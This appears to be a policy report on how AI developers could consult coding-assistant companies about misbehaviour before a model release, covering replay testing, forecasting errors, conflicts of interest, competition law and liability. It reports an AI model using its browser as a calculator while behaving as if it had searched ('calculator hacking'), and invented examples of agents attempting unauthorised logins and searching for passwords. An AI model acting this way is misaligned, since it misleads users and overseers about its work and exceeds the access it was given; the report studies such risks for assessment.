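Before a model's release, its provider's records can only describe earlier models. OpenAI's measurements show how well records of one version apply to the next.

| Forbidden content | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 |

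Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that their replay method was no better on average than assuming nothing would change. For many kinds, the old rate was a good guess. Replay did better than the old rate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Old data is therefore a poor guide in the cases that matter most to an assessor, who can't know in advance which those are.

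A new model can also fail in ways its predecessors never did. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, which OpenAI's researchers named "calculator hacking". Records of GPT-5 would not have revealed it. Even after the researchers knew about the behaviour, they underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4 by a factor of about 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, their worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

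A coding-assistant company could therefore help more by replaying its old sessions with the new model than by sending old counts. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 of its employees' Codex sessions. Letting an untested model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another model simulated the results of its commands. The researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier results and read-only access to network services. When a model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have these aids, that rate fell to 11.6%.

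OpenAI had the complete code for these sessions because its own staff had written it. Only Cursor and its customers could provide the complete code for sessions in Cursor.

A provider's figures also need a date, even when the model stays the same. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one OpenAI model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during this time, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from users.

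### What people believe and what researchers measure

Consultations also produce judgements, such as an engineer's opinion that a new model is more careful than the old one. METR's randomised trial of AI tools shows that sincere, experienced people can badly misjudge comparisons like this.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For almost every task, the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

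| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The measurement relied partly on self-report, because the programmers logged their own hours, but the researchers also collected screen recordings and closely examined 143 hours of them. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They were wrong about the difference AI made, which they could judge only by imagining the same task without it.

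A coding-assistant company can report what happened in its product, but to claim that the new model is safer than the old one, it also has to imagine how the old one would have handled the same tasks. It is better to run both models on those tasks.

METR (2025) considered the poor estimates a much more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold more generally. Its follow-up, reported in February (METR, 2026), supports that caution. The study covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

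METR called these results "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup had grown. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. A participant in the first trial, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, had also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. METR therefore believes the true speedup is probably larger than it measured. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the speedup at 5% to 25% depending on the context, using assumptions chosen to favour large effects.

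Consultations can suffer from selection bias. If the companies that rely most on unsupervised agents are also the least willing to take part, the developer will hear mainly from cautious ones.

Results can also change as people pass them on. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although that estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster. An assessor should ask for the original figures, not another company's summary.

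Knowing about the bias may affect how people answer. In a May survey by METR (2026) about how much AI increased the value of people's work, METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects its staff had its earlier findings in mind.

The trial provides little direct evidence about safety, because Becker and his co-authors measured time rather than dangerous commands and questioned individual programmers rather than companies with logs. People who overestimate how much a tool helps them might also overestimate how safe it is, but the trial didn't test this.

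Data from the analytics company Faros AI come somewhat closer. According to *Vibe Coding*, Faros followed 22,000 programmers and found by May 2026 that individuals were still getting more done with AI, but bugs per programmer and incidents per proposed code change had grown several times faster than output. A programmer who feels more productive may not see the extra incidents, because colleagues often deal with them later.

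### Companies with something to gain or lose

Even an honest company can make these mistakes, and some may have reasons not to be fully honest. In the invented example, Maker C depends on the developer's model. It might play down failures to keep its early access to new models, or blame the model for a fault in its own scaffold. Maker A trains rival models and would benefit if the developer delayed its release, so it might exaggerate failures. But if its own model has the same fault, it might prefer that nobody look for it. A company that is both customer and competitor, as Cursor can be, has all of these motives.

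The assessor therefore can't assume that every answer errs in the same direction. It can give more weight to answers that make the company giving them look bad. Maker C's admission that 60% of its sessions had neither approval nor a sandbox could drive customers away, so it is probably true. Maker B's first estimate, that users catch 60% of unauthorised logins, deserves less weight because Maker B sells careful review to banks and the estimate made it look good.

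Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, an "independent external" evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its associated companies, and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control.

Maker C clearly fails this test, because its product would stop working without the model. Maker B depends on it just as much, although it buys the model from a cloud host. Maker A depends on the developer less, because it could switch its users to its own models. But if it sells access to the developer's model, it would probably still fail, because any dependence fails the Code's test.

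A rival that didn't use the developer's model might meet the Code's definition, even though it would profit from a bad result, because the definition concerns the signatory's influence over the evaluator and doesn't expressly exclude competitors. Evaluators also need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. A coding-assistant company might have the expertise to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but probably not of biological weapons.

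If a coding-assistant company fails the test, the developer can still use its answers in the risk assessment, but can't count them as the independent evaluation that the Code normally requires. If the developer can't find a qualified evaluator, it has to take the additional uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories may not store or analyse data from an independent evaluator's tests without permission, but a company that fails the test would need its contract to include the same protection.

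A company that fails the test can still be the best source of a fact. Only Maker C has the logs of its overnight agents, and an independent evaluator can't reconstruct them. But the evaluator is better placed to check whether Maker C counted correctly and to judge what the count means for the model.

### Checking the answers

The assessor can give each kind of answer a different weight, depending on how easily someone else could check it.

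| Answer | Main weakness | Check | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our product asks for approval by default" | May apply only to some versions or customers | Install the product and look | As a fact about that version |
| "25% of sessions run without approval" | Depends on what counts as a session | Audit a random sample | As an estimate with a range |
| "We found five unauthorised logins" | Undetected and unreported cases | Read the transcripts and plant test cases | As a minimum, then corrected |
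| "We have seen no such failures" | The company may not have looked | Ask how it searched, and in how many sessions | As an upper limit, if the shares are known |
| "The new model is more careful" | Relies on an imagined comparison | Run both models on the same tasks | As a reason to test |

Raw counts allow the assessor to find mistakes, whether honest or dishonest. OpenAI's researchers publicly registered their forecasts before they looked at the results for GPT-5.4. They later found that they had copied one of the old rates wrongly, as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made their own method look better. They could correct the mistake, and readers can see what changed, because they had published the underlying numbers and the history of their forecasts. If a company told a developer only that its failure rate was "low", the developer could not find a mistake like this.

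Asking several companies helps if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If three companies use the same monitoring software and it can't recognise a certain kind of login, all three will report that they found none. Their agreement would then count for little more than one answer, so the assessor should ask how each company searched.

Audits work best for common behaviour. An auditor who reads 2,000 randomly chosen sessions can estimate the frequency of a behaviour that occurs in 25% of sessions to within about two percentage points, but will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. For rare failures, the auditor should examine how the company finds them, for instance by planting cases without warning the staff. When a company supplies example transcripts, the auditor should choose them at random. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office at least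 five random samples from each relevant test, and a developer could ask its sources for the same.

The assessor should also include the uncertainty in its own conclusion. The Code allows it to express risk as a range or a probability distribution, so it doesn't have to turn "between 12 and 500 failures" into a single number. If the model would be acceptable at 500 failures, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If it would be acceptable at 12 but not at 500, the developer could pay for a planted-failure test before the release, or decide as if the number were 500.

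A developer that consults the same companies repeatedly can also learn how accurate they are. It can ask each company for a written forecast before a release, then compare that forecast with the actual count afterwards. If Maker B predicted 20 login attempts a month for three successive models and found about 60 each time, the developer would have good reason to triple Maker B's next forecast. The Code gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as an example of what a signatory should consider when setting its safety margin.

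## What stands in the way of consultation?

A developer needs a lasting relationship with companies to consult them before every release, but many of the companies with the best records are its competitors. Even when both sides are willing to share information, their lawyers may advise against it, and a newer model may come out before the consultation is finished.

### Rivalry

Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX bought Cursor for a coding agent that could compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Cursor also develops models that compete with those of these companies. According to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and helped train SpaceX's Grok.

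The logs that would help a risk assessment are also commercially valuable, so the model developer and the company building a product on the model each have a reason to limit what the other can see or keep. For example, the log of a coding session shows how a coding assistant works and where its users get stuck, which would help the model developer improve its own assistant. The log also contains the model's outputs, which the assistant's maker could use to train a competing model.

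Developers have cut off rivals' access to their models before. Sina's *AI编程商战启动* (2026) reports that the coding-assistant company Windsurf said in June 2025 that Anthropic had sharply reduced its access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. *Access Revoked*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access two months later, after discovering that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested each other's models for safety that same summer. Benchmarking can be part of a product launch or a risk assessment, so a developer that wants rivals to test its models for safety should expressly permit this in its terms.

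The dispute over Cursor lasted longer. SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed a cut-off on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It complained that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to AI Central, the violation was using OpenAI's models to generate training data, which Musk called standard practice in the industry.

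OpenAI's contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks, though Cursor could choose an earlier end date.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. Anthropic promised the same day to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

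The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which by then had renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement has stronger protections for how customers use OpenAI's models and their outputs. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the companies kept the financial terms private. They also haven't explained what the protections are.

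Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses by the technology site TechCrunch about why OpenAI changed its mind. One is that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned stock-market listing, but the company hasn't given a reason.

OpenAI had also decided not to supply Cursor with future models, including Astra. While that decision stood, Cursor couldn't have used its contract to test Astra in its own scaffold, the kind of test a consultation depends on. But programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cut-off, by entering their own API keys or going through a cloud host. Some of the same risks would therefore have remained, while OpenAI would have lost the contract through which it could most easily ask Cursor about them.

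It is hard to tell how much of this was rivalry. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), written three months before the reversal, argued that the withdrawal made access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. OpenAI presented the decision as a matter of trust, writing that more capable models gave it a greater responsibility to ensure that customers kept to its terms. A developer that doubts a customer's promises has a good safety reason to withhold a powerful model, even if the developer also gains when that customer's users switch to its own product.

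European law gives a customer in Cursor's position little protection. As The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out, the EU's cloud-switching rules let customers leave a provider on two months' notice and take their data, but don't protect customers whose provider stops supplying them. Nobody has ruled on whether they cover model APIs.

The best available remedy is probably a separate safety agreement, in which both companies could promise to keep reporting serious failures for as long as anyone uses the model in the product, even after a takeover or the cancellation of the supply contract. This wouldn't have resolved OpenAI's complaint, because a company that expects its partner to break one contract has little reason to trust a second. In that case the two sides would need an independent organisation to hold the data.

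### Competition law

Competition law stops rivals from coordinating when they should be competing. The main rules are Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act. Rivals can break these rules without agreeing on a price, because a company that knows what its competitor plans can adjust its own plans to match. Under EU case law, a company that only listens is presumed to use what it hears unless it openly distances itself.

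A model developer has little to worry about when it consults a customer, unless that customer is also a rival, like Maker A in the invented consultation. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat future prices and plans as especially sensitive. Information is less sensitive if it is old, public, or combined so that nobody can identify a single company. The table applies these principles to a consultation.

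| Information | Concern | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of models or assistants | Among the most serious | Leave them out |
| Release date of a new model | A rival could time its own launch | Tell only the staff who run the tests |
| Planned changes to a product | Reveals strategy | Report them once they are public |
| Number of sessions per month | Close to a sales figure | Give percentages, or let an independent organisation add up the totals |
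| Share of sessions without approval | Some commercial value | Combine several companies' older figures |
| Jailbreaks and vulnerabilities | Usually low | Share directly, with limits on who sees them |
| Test methods | Usually low | Publish or share directly |

By this standard, the developer in the example should have handled some of its questions differently. It asked all three makers for monthly session counts and lists of planned changes, even though Maker A competes with it in both models and assistants.

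A European case on diesel cars shows how technical exchange between rivals can lead to a cartel. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had held regular meetings about the technology. The Commission told them that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid and discussions of the fluid's quality.

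Model developers can share a test for dangerous behaviour, but they would be in trouble under competition law if they agreed not to offer stronger safeguards than the Code of Practice requires. Jointly deciding to delay new models would also be risky, even for safety reasons. EU law permits some restrictive agreements when consumers benefit enough, but the companies have to prove that they do. It is safer for developers to share the evidence and decide separately what to release.

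A 1996 American policy for health care, which lawyers in other industries also relied on, set a numerical test for exchanging price or cost data. An exchange was normally safe if an independent party collected the data, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic combined at least five companies, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it. The invented consultation would have failed this test because it had three companies and Maker A accounted for 73% of the sessions. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the policy in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so Meserole's plea to Congress for clearer guidance is understandable.

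The agencies have been more encouraging about security, stating in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. That reasoning fits information about jailbreaks and stolen passwords fairly well, but not statistics about how customers use a product. A similar statement about AI safety, with examples of permitted questions, would probably help more than anything the companies could write themselves. Until the agencies issue one, a group of developers can describe a planned exchange to the authorities and ask for an opinion. An opinion may take months, so this suits a permanent arrangement better than a consultation before a particular release.

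Some companies may use competition law as an excuse to withhold information. A report that an agent searches for passwords contains nothing about prices or strategy, so a company that refuses to share it on competition grounds should have to explain why.

### Liability

A company that reports a danger creates a record that it knew about the danger. Suppose Maker C emails the developer in March that Maker C's agents keep trying to log in to other companies' systems, but continues to sell the product unchanged. In June an agent succeeds and causes damage. The victim sues for negligence and has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and can do so with Maker C's own email. American courts can also order companies to hand over internal documents before a trial, and may award punitive damages if a company knowingly ignored a danger. The developer has much the same problem, because it received the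 email.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Maker C to answer by phone, or to write something vague. Either answer would be much less useful to the assessor, who needs counts, dates and transcripts.

However, a company that stays silent or avoids looking for dangers can still lose a negligence case, because courts usually ask what a reasonable company would have known. A record of the danger is most damaging to a company that did nothing about it. If Maker C had reported the logins and turned on a sandbox the same week, its email would have been evidence of care.

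The EU's new Product Liability Directive also weakens the case for staying silent. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer harm don't have to prove that the company was at fault, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. But the directive protects only individuals, and doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. If an AI agent deleted a bank's database, the bank would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

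Other industries protect people who report mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report theirs to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator doesn't use the reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Under a 2005 American patient safety law, courts generally can't obtain the analyses that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations, but patients who sue can still get the original medical records.

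The hospital rule seems the better model for consultations. A law could protect the summary that Maker C writes for the developer while still letting courts obtain its logs, so victims would keep any evidence that would have existed without the consultation. The Code's statement that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing offers much less protection, because it covers reports to authorities rather than answers to a developer, and a voluntary code can't bind a court.

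### Time and cost

The Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as suitable for a typical evaluation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model changed about every seven weeks, so an evaluation takes more than half of that time. Suppose that lawyers need three weeks to agree on confidentiality, the companies need two weeks to answer, and the developer then uses their answers to design its tests. With a four-week evaluation, the process would take nine weeks, by which time another model would probably be in the lead.

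The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because Epoch's figure covers the whole industry and no single developer has to finish an assessment every seven weeks. But a developer that sees a rival overtake it may be tempted to skip the consultation, which the Code doesn't explicitly require. The developer can save most of the time consultation takes by preparing in advance. It can sign confidentiality agreements before it has a model to discuss, and it can update facts about products every quarter. That leaves only the tests of the new model for the weeks before release, and these can run at the same time as the developer's own tests.

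An application provider that offers every developer's models has to keep up with the whole industry's releases. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and send Maker C the eight questions from the earlier table each time. If each question takes half a day to answer, Maker C spends 80 working days a year on them, more than a third of one engineer's time. Answering a common questionnaire once a quarter for all five developers would take 16 days a year.

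Maker C would also have to test each new model, which at 200 runs per model would mean 4,000 runs a year. The developers could pay for these runs, since they benefit from the results, but this would make a small company more dependent on them. The developers could also use the same tasks, so that Maker C has to prepare the tasks only once.

### The companies nobody asks

A developer with little time will probably consult the partners it already knows, which are mostly large. This can distort the result even if every answer is accurate. In the invented example, Maker C has only 9% of the sessions but 43% of the unprotected ones, meaning those with neither approval nor a sandbox. A developer that consulted only Makers A and B would conclude that 8% of sessions were unprotected, while the figure for all three is nearly 13%.

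Rivalry can also distort the choice of whom to consult. If OpenAI had ended its contract with Cursor, it would have had more difficulty consulting the maker of a widely used assistant, for reasons unrelated to how Cursor's customers supervise their agents.

Besides choosing makers that differ, as in the invented example, the developer could reserve a place for one whose product is for beginners and send a short questionnaire to a random sample of small API customers. A small company is more likely to answer if the developer pays for its time and asks three questions instead of eight.

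Developers of open-weight models have a harder task, because they may not know who their users are. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 became the basis of Composer 2, so people who used Composer 2 in Cursor saw another company's name. Moonshot could learn about such a product from public announcements and contact its maker, but it would have no announcement to go on if a company ran the model privately. An open-weight developer could invite users to register and report problems, but careful users are the most likely to respond.

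Criminals won't answer an assessor's questionnaire. Coding-assistant companies can describe the attackers they caught, but these may be less skilled than the ones they missed, and an attacker who builds a private scaffold around an open-weight model leaves no records with any of these companies. For criminal uses, the assessor has to rely on victims, security companies and the police, and on its own tests of what a skilled attacker could do. Low reported misuse among the companies it consulted is a poor reason to lower its estimate of the cyber risk.

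### When no company is responsible for the whole

Even if companies overcame these obstacles, better disclosure might not be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents create a "many hands problem", in which several companies develop and deploy an agent and none is responsible for everything it does. Disclosure duties don't change how that responsibility is divided. In their view, the AI Act is based on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. These assumptions may hold for conventional products but are less reliable when an agent can choose its own steps.

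Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices. The first version lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. If Anthropic had given the newspaper its own results beforehand, they would have been accurate but a poor guide to what happened there. This is one very low-stakes comparison, but it illustrates how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the people around it.

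The problem grows when an agent combines several models. Schnurr gives the example of a financial adviser with separate agents for data, trading analysis, execution and risk, each with its own model. Suppose the data agent supplies yesterday's price, the risk agent uses it without checking it, and the execution agent buys. All the model developers could have disclosed accurate test results even if nobody had tested the combination. Schnurr recognises that such interactions can produce new behaviour, and that somebody therefore has to analyse the whole system.

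Unlike disclosure, a contract can name the company that must carry out that analysis. It can also give that company a right to the logs it needs and state who must stop the agent if something goes wrong. For high-risk systems, the AI Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for such contracts. Schnurr thinks this kind of guidance could reduce companies' uncertainty about their duties, but he warns that rigid terms would soon be out of date and prefers general principles with worked examples.

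Similar templates for consultations would shorten the negotiations and give small companies a fairer starting point than a contract written by the developer's lawyers. They could also include common definitions of "session" and "failure".

But contracts work only between companies that know they are dealing with each other. Schnurr considers it particularly difficult to get a written agreement from a web service that an agent calls while running. Regulators may not see the whole system either. The AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues think this division could delay intervention when an agent causes harm.

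The argument is therefore strongest for agents that choose services as they go, and weaker for an ordinary coding assistant, whose maker knows which models it offers and already has a contract with each developer or cloud host. The maker could agree to test every model in its scaffold and report what it finds, while the developer tests the model more broadly. When an agent can also connect to services that have signed no contract, the maker is still the best company to answer for the combination, because it decides which connections the product allows by default.
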